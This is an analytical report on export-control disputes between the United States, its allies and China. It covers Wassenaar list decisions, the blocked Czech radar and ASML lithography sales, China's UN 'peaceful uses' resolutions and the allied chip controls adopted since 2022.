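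American pressure is the best explanation for the reversal. The United States had no legal power over the sale, and its diplomats knew this. In January 2005 the embassy recommended that Washington consider agreeing to the weaker version for Pakistan. It warned that the Czech foreign ministry might otherwise stop consulting the Americans "on a voluntary basis", including in cases where the United States had a strong interest in preventing a sale, such as the recent Chinese deal.

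Another cable from the U.S. Embassy Prague (2005) says that the Czech and U.S. governments had agreed in 2004 to review sales of sensitive systems such as VERA in advance. The Americans promised to try to give their views within 30 days. Concern about China affected these reviews even when China was not the buyer. The United States opposed selling VERA-E to Pakistan mainly because Pakistan might pass it on to China, according to U.S. Embassy Prague's *Czech MFA Solicits US Opinion on Potential Sale of Passive Radar* (2004), and in July 2004 Prague refused to let ERA market it there. When ERA came back with the weaker version, it offered to build in GPS equipment that would show the system's location and to accept unannounced inspections.

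This resembled CoCom's reviews of its members' exports more than anything in the Wassenaar rules, but it involved only two governments, and the Czechs could have ended it.

### A Dutch machine for a Chinese chipmaker

ASML, a Dutch company, dominates the market for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print much finer patterns than earlier machines can, which makes chips faster and more powerful. A Chinese customer ordered one of these machines for $150 million. Silicon UK's *US 'Pressured' Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale* dates the order to April 2018. ASML has never named the customer, but press reports identify it as Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker.

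The Dutch government licensed the export that year. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published in January 2020, reconstructs the American campaign from interviews with people familiar with it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The Netherlands licenses the sale; the United States begins its campaign |
| Late 2018 and January 2019 | Pentagon officials discuss the security risks with Dutch officials at the Dutch embassy in Washington |
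| June 2019 | Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, visits the Netherlands and urges Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale |
| 30 June 2019 | The licence expires unused |
| 18 July 2019 | Rutte visits the White House, where officials raise the sale and give him an intelligence report on what China could do with the technology |
| July and August 2019 | The usual eight-week period for considering a renewal passes without a new licence |
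| January 2020 | ASML is still waiting for an answer to a new application |

American officials had first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US rules allowed them to require an American licence for many high-tech products shipped from other countries to China, if American components made up more than 25 per cent of the value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and found that it did not reach the threshold, so officials had to rely on persuasion. The department was also considering a lower threshold for some cases.

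The control list mattered more here than in the radar case. EUV machines were on Wassenaar's Dual-Use List, so ASML needed a Dutch export licence, and the United States could lobby against that licence. If the machine had been unlisted, the Dutch would probably have had to create a national control or find another legal ground to stop the sale. The list also helped the Americans present the sale as a shared security problem. Van Gerven, in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure*, pointed out that Washington had no formal means of stopping ASML but could appeal to the Arrangement. The Dutch were not bound to accept such an appeal.

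The Netherlands required a licence for the machine both in 2018, when it approved the sale, and in 2019, when it did not, so the list did not decide the outcome. Being listed also does not reliably predict refusal. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that even American officials had historically approved most licences for listed chip technology. ASML kept shipping earlier kinds of machines to China and expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020.

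Reuters wrote that the American pressure appeared to have worked, but the evidence is circumstantial. A Dutch foreign ministry spokeswoman said only that her government had "sovereign discretion" over such licences and would not discuss individual cases. Some of the unnamed sources were American and may have wanted credit for the result. The licence had also expired before Rutte saw the intelligence report, so the White House meeting can explain only why the Dutch did not issue a new one. Still, the Dutch had approved the sale before the American campaign, and they had a strong commercial reason to do so again, since ASML was one of the country's most valuable companies. Without American pressure, they would probably have renewed the licence.

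The United States had no greater rights under the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2019 than in 1998, when it protested unsuccessfully over the German company Aixtron's sale to China. This time it acted before the delivery and involved the secretary of state and the White House. The Dutch could also give way without publicly refusing the sale, by not issuing another licence.

### The chip technology added in December 2019

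Wassenaar's members met in Vienna on 4 and 5 December 2019, five months after Rutte's visit, and added more chipmaking technology to the Dual-Use List. According to the Arms Control Association, they agreed unanimously on controls in areas that included cyberwarfare software, communications monitoring, suborbital craft, lithography and the production of substrates for high-end chips.

The United States added six of these items to its own rules in October 2020. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Add Emerging Technologies* shows that two concerned the most advanced chips at the time. One was software for designing EUV masks, which carry the pattern that a lithography machine prints on the wafer. The software adjusts that pattern so that the printed circuit comes out as intended. The other was technology for finishing wafers for 5-nanometre production.

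These additions covered things a company would need to use an EUV machine. They cannot have blocked the sale of the machine itself, because it was already on the list and the Dutch had already let its licence lapse.

The Japan Times (2020) wrote that the new controls were "apparently aimed" at keeping military technology from states like China, North Korea and Iran. The newspaper had unnamed sources for the agreement, but the aim was its own inference. It also linked the agreement to fears of cyberattacks during a standoff between the United States and Iran, which fits the hacking and surveillance software better than the chip items. The US government gave a more general reason in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2020), which states that the six technologies were essential to US national security and that the Wassenaar decision put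 their export under multilateral control.

Under the consensus rule, Russia had to agree to all of this, and it is unlikely to have knowingly joined a plan to hold back China. The entries also did not single China out, since the licence requirements would apply to sales to Russia's own companies too. Taiwan, like China, is outside the Arrangement, and its largest chipmaker, TSMC, was one of the few companies in the world that could make the most sophisticated chips. The new entries therefore covered sales to TSMC as well as to SMIC. A government that wanted to supply only one of them had to distinguish between them when it decided on licences.

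Russia's consent is weaker evidence of what the states proposing the chip items wanted. A government can propose an entry with China in mind but defend it on technical grounds, and Russia can accept it because the item has military uses. Of the three countries that The Japan Times named, only China had a chip industry with any prospect of using EUV masks or 5-nanometre wafers soon. The United States had also just spent more than a year trying to keep an EUV machine out of China. Some members therefore probably had China in mind when they supported the chip items, but the Arrangement as a whole had not adopted the aim of targeting China.

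### How the sales look from China

In an article for the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, wrote that the Arrangement had long symbolised China's isolation, that people in China saw it as "hostile and humiliating", and that it had driven the country towards self-reliance in defence technology. The newspaper cited no survey and quoted nobody who held this view, so it is hard to tell how widespread the view is. The article used the ASML order as an example of American pressure over an item on the Wassenaar list, but noted that the exporting government makes the final decision.

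Some Chinese specialists say the West has opposed the modernisation of China's armed forces ever since the CoCom embargo of the 1950s. Bräuner and colleagues cite a 2010 article in the Chinese magazine *Ordnance Knowledge* whose title describes the lifting of the European arms embargo as "the 18th lie". Their summary of this history starts with CoCom and its China Committee and ends with the embargoes that followed 1989.

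The story omits much of the West's military trade with China. In the 1980s the United States let China buy arms through its government-to-government sales programme, and France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain also sold it large amounts of military equipment. Even after 1989, China obtained French military helicopters and used French technology to build its own.

The two blocked sales support part of the Chinese view. In each case the seller had a valid licence from its own government. The United States was not a party to either sale, but its objections outweighed the licences. China had no right to a hearing, and the Dutch gave no reason. After the radar sale collapsed, the United States bought one of the same radars. A Chinese buyer would understandably find such treatment hostile and humiliating.

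Both sales would probably have gone ahead without American pressure. Prague and The Hague each negotiated with Washington alone, and there is no sign that other Wassenaar members took part in either decision, so neither case shows the Arrangement acting as a collective blockade. Membership did not stop the two governments from granting the licences or oblige them to change their minds. The Arrangement's common list did help to ensure that the exporters had to ask for permission, which made it easier for the United States to intervene.

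The complaint about humiliation fits the European embargo better, because the embargo names China and the Wassenaar rules name no country. Until 2012 Chinese diplomats lobbied European governments to lift the embargo. According to Bräuner and colleagues, they saw it as a diplomatic affront as well as an obstacle to buying technology. Under Xi Jinping they stopped lobbying in public. The change came as China's arms industry was becoming more capable, so China had less need to buy complete weapons from Europe.

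This is also the best evidence that the restrictions encouraged self-reliance. By 2015 China could build its own aircraft and ships but still depended on foreign suppliers for engines and some electronics. Bräuner and colleagues thought that even if Western governments relaxed their controls, China would not necessarily buy many more weapons from them. The South China Morning Post now lists Chinese achievements including hypersonic missiles, high-power lasers and a drone carrier with electromagnetic catapults, and says some Chinese military technology is better than its Western equivalents.

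But being refused foreign technology was only one of the causes. China also had a fast-growing defence budget, reformed its arms industry, bought weapons from Russia and used Western components that the embargo had not stopped. Reuters described China as already investing tens of billions of dollars to catch up in chipmaking when it ran into the American campaign, so losing the EUV machine could have strengthened that effort but not started it.

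China has also continued to buy from ERA, the company whose radar sale to China was blocked. In 2018 the Chinese civil aviation authority certified ERA as the first foreign supplier of air traffic surveillance systems for Chinese airports, according to *Pardubická ERA dobývá čínské nebe* (Seiner, 2018). By then ERA belonged to the Omnipol group.

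## China's campaign at the United Nations against a "new CoCom"

In October 2019, while ASML was waiting for a new Dutch licence, Fu Cong, a senior Chinese diplomat, accused the United States of trying to revive CoCom. In *Remarks by Director General FU Cong at the Opening Session*, Fu (2019) singled out "Coalitions of Caution", an American name for governments that would agree to be more careful about sending technology to China. Fu also attacked the export control regimes for their "cartel-like modality" and wanted a more open mechanism to replace them.

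Two years later China took the complaint to the UN General Assembly. It submitted a draft resolution on "peaceful uses", its term for the right it says all states have to obtain technology for civilian purposes. According to China Daily, this was the first arms control measure China had proposed at the UN in 30 years. The Assembly has adopted four versions, the latest in December 2026. China makes its accusation about a "new CoCom" mostly in the papers it publishes alongside the resolutions.

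### The charge in the 2022 submission

The first resolution asked governments to send their views to the UN Secretary-General. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied with *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2022), which is the main statement of China's position and is more favorable to the regimes than Fu had been. The ministry wrote that all four "play important roles" in non-proliferation, and that many countries, including China, draw on their control lists and best practices. It was willing to develop relations with the three regimes that China has not joined.

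The ministry also cited the regimes' own promises, including Wassenaar's founding commitment not to be directed against any state or impede genuine civilian trade, and similar assurances in the documents of the other three regimes. China can therefore present itself as asking the members to honor commitments they have already made.

The ministry criticizes the regimes directly but briefly. It says they are not inclusive or transparent enough, despite their outreach, and that their members alone decide on controls that affect everyone. It thinks exporters, importers and users should settle such questions together.

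The ministry directs most of its anger at "certain countries". It lists seven kinds of wrongdoing, most of them national measures such as blacklisting foreign companies and refusing visas to scientists. It also objects to the abuse of "catch-all" rules, under which officials can demand a licence for an item that is on no list. Only one of the seven complaints is about the regimes. The ministry accuses certain countries of working to turn the regimes into a new CoCom and of forming "small cliques" with allies. It tells the other members to "remain on high alert against this attempt".

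China gives no example of a change that made a regime more like CoCom. The best candidate would be the chip technology that Wassenaar added to its list in December 2019, but Russia agreed to that, and the entries applied to sales to every country. To become like CoCom, Wassenaar would need target countries and a veto over its members' sales, and Russia would have to consent to both. *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter by Brockmann and Héau in SIPRI's yearbook, describes the creation of Wassenaar as a move away from CoCom's practice of targeting a group of adversaries.

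The charge is therefore wrong about Wassenaar. The complaint about small cliques is more plausible, since a few allies can agree on controls without asking Russia.

By October 2024 the ministry had changed its accusation from converting the regimes to intending to rebuild CoCom. Its *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution* (2024) said that "a certain country" had openly expressed this intention, and that this would lead the existing arrangements "to a dead end". The new accusation has some basis, because Brockmann and Héau report that some researchers and former officials, mainly Americans, had proposed a fifth regime amid doubts about those that include Russia. But former officials do not speak for a government, and the ministry did not quote anyone to support its claim.

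### What China proposed

Some of the proposals in China's 2022 submission would only add meetings to the UN calendar. China suggested that the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, take up peaceful uses every year, perhaps together with the committee on economic affairs. It also proposed a high-level conference every two years, and either a group of government experts or an open working group. It suggested that the review conferences of the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons give the subject priority.

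China wanted the four regimes to be open to "all interested and eligible countries". It also wanted them to take part in the UN discussions, report any tightening of controls, explain why it was valid, and ask other countries for their views. The word "eligible" would let members keep their admission criteria. China itself needs such criteria to justify keeping India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

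Wassenaar could meet part of the request for transparency fairly easily. Its lists are already public, and members could publish a short justification for each new entry. Consulting non-members before a decision would be harder, because the discussions are confidential and may cover what members know about one another's weapons.

The boldest proposal was a "universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory regime" under the General Assembly. It would hold regular talks, connect countries that need technology or assistance to those that can provide it, and run a voluntary fund. It would also host discussions on export control rules and lists that could apply to every country. China asked governments only to explore whether such a body was feasible, and said they would have to negotiate it.

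There is a reasonable case for the idea. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to control exports related to weapons of mass destruction. Every state therefore has an interest in the rules, but most had no part in writing the lists that serve as the international standard.

A universal regime could not do much of what the existing regimes do. Wassenaar members notify one another of the buyers they refuse, and could hardly share those notices with the buyers' own governments. The 42 members already struggle to agree on technical thresholds, and 193 countries would find it harder. A body that only hosted discussions would avoid most of these problems but change little. The ministry did not explain how the new body would make decisions or whether it would replace the four regimes.

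In a 2026 analysis of China's export controls for SIPRI, Giovanna Maletta and Fei Su note that China's messaging in 2022 left open the possibility of alternatives to the regimes. China has since been more cautious. In the 2024 working paper, the ministry does not propose a new body and argues that a UN dialogue could improve the legitimacy of the existing arrangements. It does repeat the long-standing view of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, that universal agreements are the best way to deal with proliferation.

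### Who voted for the resolutions

The UN General Assembly adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. It adopted a second resolution under the same title on 7 December 2022 and a third on 2 December 2024. The third passed by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions.

Support thus grew by 27 votes in three years, while opposition did not shrink. Most of the growth matches higher turnout. Thirty of the UN's 193 members cast no vote in 2021, when the Assembly voted on Christmas Eve, and only 11 cast none in 2024. Abstentions fell by eight.

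The First Committee's 2024 report shows that 38 of Wassenaar's 42 members voted against the draft that November. Russia and South Africa voted in favour, and India and Mexico abstained. The other 15 opponents were Israel, 11 small European states, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau.

China's supporters included most of Africa, the Arab states, Central Asia and nearly all of South-East Asia. Latin America was split. Brazil, Colombia and Peru voted in favour, Chile and Mexico abstained, and Argentina voted against.

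The committee also voted separately on two disputed paragraphs.

| Vote in the First Committee, 6 November 2024 | For | Against | Abstaining | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph criticising export restrictions | 87 | 53 | 22 | Abstained | Against |
| Paragraph on further dialogue and guiding principles | 94 | 53 | 17 | For | Against |
| Whole draft | 102 | 53 | 25 | For | Abstained |

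The paragraph on restrictions comes closest to the charge of a new CoCom. It expresses concern about coercive measures that break international law and "the attempt to impose these measures through non-proliferation control arrangements". It had the least support of the three, although much of the difference is because 18 fewer countries voted on it than on the whole draft. Brazil, Iran, Myanmar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates abstained on the paragraph but then voted for the resolution. At least some governments seem to have preferred the general principle to the accusation.

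Russia co-sponsored the resolution in 2021 and 2024, although it belongs to Wassenaar, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group and can block new controls in all of them. Western sanctions, however, have given Russia its own reasons to complain about unilateral measures.

### How the wording changed

Maletta and Su call the 2024 resolution more moderate than its predecessors because the only specific step it suggests is "formulating guiding principles as appropriate". That step is indeed more modest than those of 2021, when the Assembly asked for national submissions and a report from the Secretary-General, and China then used its submission to propose expert groups and a new regime.

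The demands on the regimes also softened. China Daily described the 2021 draft as urging them to remain "open and transparent". In 2024 the Assembly wanted them to be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". A regime could claim to be inclusive by consulting outsiders, whereas "open" suggests that it should admit them. According to the ministry's summary of the earlier text, the regimes were to ensure there were no restrictions on technology that developing countries needed for sustainable development. In the 2024 text, the Assembly objected only to "undue" restrictions, without defining the word.

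But the complaint about national measures became sharper. In the working paper, the ministry explains that its 2024 draft added language on "undue and increasing restrictions" and on unilateral coercive measures. China borrowed this language from summit documents of the Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77, another large group of developing countries. In the resolution, China therefore asks less of Wassenaar than before but is harder on countries that impose sanctions alone.

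China did not submit a version in 2025 because the Assembly had put the subject on its agenda for 2026. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reported that Sun Xiaobo, China's arms control director, called for more cooperation on the peaceful use of technology on 8 October 2026. The First Committee approved a fourth draft on 31 October, Beijing time. Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) quoted the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning as saying that the text urged states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their own international obligations. The 2024 resolution contains a similar request.

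The full Assembly adopted the fourth resolution on 4 December, Beijing time. Guo Jiakun, another spokesperson, said it had again passed with a high vote but gave no figures (万 and 曹, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, Xinhua, 2026). He said the technology gap between rich and poor countries was widening as artificial intelligence and other new technologies developed quickly. He also condemned attempts to build a "technology iron curtain".

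### The white papers of 2021 and 2025

The Chinese government published its 2021 white paper on export controls five days after the first resolution passed. In the paper, the government wrote that no country should abuse multilateral export control mechanisms "for the purposes of discrimination and exclusion". It wanted the regimes to have a more diverse membership. It also described China's contacts with each regime, including the application to the missile regime, but did not mention CoCom.

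In November 2025, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) repeated the government's main argument that export controls should not interfere with civilian trade and that developing countries should have a say in the rules. But it was more openly hostile to American policy. It blamed "a handful of countries" with a "small yard with high fences" mentality for cutting supply chains in the name of non-proliferation. The Biden administration had used the phrase to describe strict controls on a limited number of technologies.

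The 2025 paper's passage on the regimes is also more distant than the 2021 paper's. It says China "maintains contacts" with Wassenaar, the missile regime and the Australia Group, and encourages them to "maintain their technical nature", which presumably means they should list items for what they can do, regardless of who wants to buy them. It leaves out China's application to the missile regime and the rounds of talks. This may be due to space, because the 2025 paper covers all of arms control and the 2021 paper covered only exports. The omission would also fit a government that has given up on joining and mainly wants to keep the regimes from being used against it.

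| Date | Source | Whom China accuses | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Speech by Fu | The United States | Reviving CoCom through "Coalitions of Caution" |
| December 2021 | White paper | Nobody by name | Abusing multilateral mechanisms to exclude others |
| April 2022 | Submission to the UN | "Certain countries" | Turning the regimes into a new CoCom |
| October 2024 | Working paper | "A certain country" | Wanting to rebuild CoCom |
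| November 2025 | White paper | "A handful of countries" | Cutting off technology in the name of non-proliferation |

China names the United States as the culprit in only one of the five speeches, Fu's. It complains about restrictions on civilian technology in all five, but makes the CoCom charge less consistently.

### Whether there is a right to the technology

China bases its legal argument on three treaties, which cover nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Each contains a promise about peaceful trade. The best known is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members have an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for "the peaceful uses of nuclear energy".

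In the 2024 resolution, the Assembly recognised the inalienable right of all states to take part in the fullest possible exchange of technology "for peaceful purposes". The wording is almost the same as in Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it applies to technology in general rather than only to nuclear energy.

The Assembly also broadened a clause from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the treaty, members may not keep restrictions on chemical trade that are incompatible with their obligations "under this Convention". The Assembly urged states not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", without specifying which obligations. Because its resolutions on such matters are recommendations, the broader wording does not create a new legal duty.

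The treaties give China little help against Wassenaar. A thermal camera or a lithography machine is not nuclear, biological or chemical technology, and Wassenaar's members are supposed to consider whether another regime already covers an item before they list it. Some cases might overlap. For example, a chipmaker refused a gas such as arsine could argue that the refusal restricts the peaceful use of chemistry. But even there, the phrase "fullest possible" leaves the seller considerable discretion. The treaty argument is stronger against the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China has joined.

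The Chinese ministry appears to have noticed the gap. In the 2024 working paper, it argued that the right to peaceful uses follows from every state's right to development and is not merely a "byproduct" of non-proliferation obligations. On that argument, the right to peaceful uses would cover chips and cameras as well as reactors. However, the right to development comes mainly from declarations, and no general treaty obliges one country to sell another the technology it needs to develop.

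The ministry also weakened its claim with a concession. To reassure governments that feared losing their freedom to control exports, it wrote that states have the sovereign right to control dual-use goods "as necessary". If each state judges what is necessary, the United States can say that its chip controls qualify. China's objection then depends on what "undue" means, and the resolution gives nobody the authority to decide that.

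China has a better argument from the Wassenaar members' promise that the Arrangement will not impede genuine civilian trade. The promise is not legally binding, and members can answer that it applies to the Arrangement, which does not itself refuse sales, and not to their national licensing. Still, holding back a whole civilian industry because it belongs to a rival is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the promise. Maletta and Su point out that the United States openly says it uses export controls to promote its economic interests and sustain its "strategic technology leadership", and China is right that this goes beyond non-proliferation.

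### Whether China speaks for developing countries

Complaints about undue restrictions are older than China's campaign. According to the 2022 submission, the Non-Aligned Movement has made them at every summit since Durban in 1998. Governments inside the regimes have some sympathy too. Brockmann and Héau report that when Brazil took over the chair of the missile regime in 2023, it promised to seek a balance between control and the right to obtain technology for legitimate purposes. Some of the 101 countries that voted with China in November 2024 had their own reasons for doing so.

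They may also have a real dispute with the exporters over how much the controls harm them. In its working paper, the ministry says that "a certain country", presumably the United States, defends export controls on the grounds that they affect less than one per cent of world trade and that officials deny only a single-digit percentage of licence applications. The ministry replies that this one per cent is the most advanced equipment, and that most of the refused applications come from developing countries. It gives no figures for the refusals, but the first part of its reply is sound, because a small share of trade can include machines that are essential to a new industry. A low refusal rate also leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected to be turned down.

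China's examples reflect its own concerns more than those of other developing countries. In its 2022 submission, China complains about restrictions on artificial intelligence, semiconductors, aerospace and biomedicine. Few of the countries that voted for the resolution have a chip industry that could use an EUV machine. The ministry calls China "the largest developing country" and "also a victim", and describes the harm to China in more detail than the harm to anyone else. It also mentions countries that struggled to obtain medicines and vaccine technology during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Wassenaar's lists have little to do with either.

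Fewer countries sponsored the resolution than voted for it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 sponsors, including China, Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, which had their own disputes with the United States over sanctions. By the committee vote in 2024 there were 35 sponsors, most of them African. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa voted for the resolution without sponsoring it. India, the most populous developing country, opposed both disputed paragraphs. It had joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, and China was blocking its entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

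Many developing countries share China's complaint, but the timing suggests that China took the lead because of its own dispute with the United States. The Non-Aligned Movement had been complaining for more than twenty years before China submitted its first draft resolution. By then the United States had begun to press allies such as the Netherlands over sales to Chinese chipmakers.

The most common objection to China's case is that China restricts exports too. Maletta and Su note that its controls on critical minerals cover even materials not usually considered dual-use. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and in 2025 it put more than 50 foreign entities on a list of companies that it can bar from trade, up from four the year before. Some European importers had to supply photographs of their production lines to get a licence, and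 developing countries that buy Chinese minerals face the same licensing delays as other buyers. Beijing replies that its controls protect national security and keep its minerals out of foreign weapons, and that most of them require a licence rather than ban the sale. It said its restrictions on Japan were meant to curb Japanese "remilitarization". In the 2024 working paper, the foreign ministry had already defended every state's right to control dual-use goods. This reply is coherent, but the United States gives much the same reasons for refusing to sell advanced chips to China. Beijing can't rely on these reasons itself and dismiss them as a pretext when Washington gives them, unless it can show that the American restrictions are less necessary, and it does not try to show this in its UN papers.

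## Controls on China agreed outside Wassenaar since 2022

Since 2022 the United States and some of its allies have put much tighter controls on chips, chipmaking machines and quantum computers than the Wassenaar list requires. They adopted all of these controls without Wassenaar's agreement. Some of the American measures name China or Chinese companies, which no entry on the Wassenaar list does. These measures are the strongest support for Beijing's charge that Washington wants a new CoCom.

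### The legal limit

In 2022 Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, and Emily Weinstein, a researcher at CSET, proposed a fifth export control regime. *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse* (Vaughan and Feng, 2022) describes it as a group of "techno-democracies" aligned with the United States that would adopt tougher rules against adversaries. Wolf and Weinstein thought the existing regimes could not adopt such rules, partly for a legal reason.

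None of the four regimes is meant to keep a rival country from dominating an industry, and their lists describe items rather than countries. Members can restrict unlisted goods for a particular country or customer only in narrow cases, mainly when the goods may help make weapons of mass destruction or reach the armed forces of a country under an arms embargo.

Most allied governments had built their own laws around those mandates. Suppose a Chinese maker of phone chips ordered an unlisted machine from a European company, and American officials objected that the machine would help China overtake the West in chips. The European government would probably have no legal ground to require a licence, since the machine was not on any list and the customer made no weapons. If the machine were listed, the government could refuse the sale, but its policy would usually be to do so only when the military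 risk was clear. According to Wolf and Weinstein, earlier American attempts to recruit allies for broader controls had failed for these reasons.

They also treated Wassenaar's founding promise not to be directed against any state as a real obstacle to the controls they wanted.

Allies were limited mostly by their own national laws, which Wassenaar's rules did not prevent them from changing. In 2023, the Netherlands controlled items that Wassenaar did not, although it had no easy way to write a rule for China alone. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore goes too far when it says that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot control such items.

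Russia was a second obstacle, and reportedly blocked American proposals on quantum technology, according to Brockmann and Héau.

The response to the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 showed that allies could change their laws quickly. Within weeks many had restricted sales to Russia and Belarus of goods that were on no regime's list. American exports in the newly controlled categories fell by 95.9 per cent by value between 24 February and 1 July, compared with a year earlier. Weinstein (2022), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, quoted that figure and wanted a new regime to build on the experience. But she did not expect the allies to treat China the same way unless it invaded Taiwan, because China was more self-sufficient than Russia and at the centre of many supply chains.

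William Reinsch, who had defended Wassenaar before the Senate in 2000, wrote in CSIS's *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge* that Alan Estevez, then head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, was advocating a fifth regime. Reinsch presumed its members would be the few countries that made the technologies Washington wanted to keep from China. He liked the idea but thought the members would struggle to agree on what cooperation meant. It could mean meeting every three months to discuss trends, or it could mean reviewing and vetoing one another's exports, as CoCom members had done.

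No fifth export control regime was created, and SIPRI observed in June 2026 that proposals for one had made little progress. Governments instead adopted separate measures, which differ in whom they target and how far allies agreed to them.

| Measure | Named target | Who agreed | Wassenaar's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip rules, October 2022 | China | The United States alone | None |
| Dutch and Japanese chip-tool controls, 2023 | No country | Each government, partly under American pressure | The Dutch planned to propose theirs for the common list |
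| Quantum, chip and 3D-printing controls, from 2024 | Technologies rather than a country | Several governments and the EU, separately | Members discussed the technologies there first |
| MATCH Act, a bill of 2026 | "Countries of concern" and five Chinese companies | American legislators; the Netherlands, France and the EU object | None |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China | The United States alone | None |

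### The American rules of October 2022

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, endorsed using export controls to keep adversaries as far behind as possible in certain foundational technologies. A few weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It also restricted the work American citizens and permanent residents could do in China's chip industry.

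This aim went further than the practice GAO's auditors found in 2001, when American officials tried to keep Chinese chipmakers about two generations behind. Reinsch already thought that summer that American policy was moving from slowing China's advance to degrading its existing capabilities. Equipment makers had reported that they would need licences for machines able to make 14-nanometre chips, whereas the earlier limit was 10 nanometres. Because the larger number refers to older technology, the new limit covered equipment that the United States had previously licensed.

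The United States also relied on its foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for some goods made abroad with American technology or software. This gave Washington influence over foreign companies without their governments' consent. The United States still needed allies because Chinese buyers could turn to suppliers that did not depend on American technology. Vaughan and Feng warned that American companies would then lose sales while China still obtained the goods.

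The Trump administration has kept or expanded these controls, but SIPRI reports that it has also used export controls as leverage in trade talks with Beijing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the administration was still allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200, an older AI chip, case by case. When a government treats a security control as negotiable, its allies find it harder to justify the same control at home.

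### What the Dutch and Japanese did in 2023

The Netherlands let ASML's licence for the most advanced machine lapse in 2019. The Biden administration later lobbied the Dutch government to also restrict older, more widely used machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. In March 2023 the Dutch government announced national controls on equipment for making advanced chips, and Japan restricted its own toolmakers that year.

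China was clearly the main concern. Brockmann and Héau note that such measures have tended to follow the earlier American approach of targeting China. But the Dutch government intended to propose the same controls in Wassenaar, so it described machines and their capabilities, as the common list does, without naming a country. The minister responsible admitted that consensus was unlikely and that Russia might block the proposal.

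The Dutch could therefore present their decision as an ordinary export control that Wassenaar would have adopted had it been working normally. This is partly convincing, because equipment for making advanced chips has military uses and a technical entry applies to other destinations too. However, CSIS attributes the Dutch and Japanese steps partly to American pressure, and says both governments acted discreetly to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. They would not have needed to be discreet if they had no particular country in mind.

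ASML has continued to sell to China under the controls. Customers in China accounted for 29.1 per cent of its sales in 2025, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. The company expected that share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026.

### Parallel lists, and an absent American delegation

The separate national and EU controls on quantum computers, some chip technology and 3D printing are more closely connected to Wassenaar, because its members had discussed all three technologies there first.

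The best argument that Wassenaar helped to build the newer controls is that its meetings let officials compare technical definitions. A few governments could then copy a draft into national law after Russia had refused it. But each government chose whether to do so, and SIPRI does not describe any agreement among them to refuse sales to China. Their licence requirements are similar, but each government still decides which sales to approve.

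In March 2025 the United States began to reduce its work in the Arrangement. The Commerce Department restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments. CSIS adds that many employees have left, including experienced staff who had negotiated earlier chip controls with allies. It doubts that the department could now manage such talks, which require detailed knowledge of how companies in several countries make and supply chipmaking equipment.

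The United States is still in Wassenaar, and the members agreed on new list changes in December 2025 despite the reduced American effort. But Washington has kept its own specialists away from the meetings, which suggests that it does not see the Arrangement as its main instrument against China.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress want to make up for the missing agreement through legislation. On 2 April 2026, Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican, announced the MATCH Act, a bill meant to stop adversaries from buying essential chipmaking equipment that they cannot build themselves, whether from the United States or its partners (Office of Senator Andy Kim, *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). A companion bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*,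 2026).

The text in the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) names five Chinese companies, including Huawei, SMIC and the memory chipmaker YMTC. It does so in a non-binding opening section. The binding parts refer to "countries of concern", which include China, Russia and Iran, according to Manufacturing Dive. They set out a timetable:

- The Commerce and State Departments start negotiating with allied supplier countries at once. They ask each to refuse sales of essential machines to any country of concern, and to refuse a wider range of items to certain factories.
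- Within 60 days, the departments list those machines and factories.
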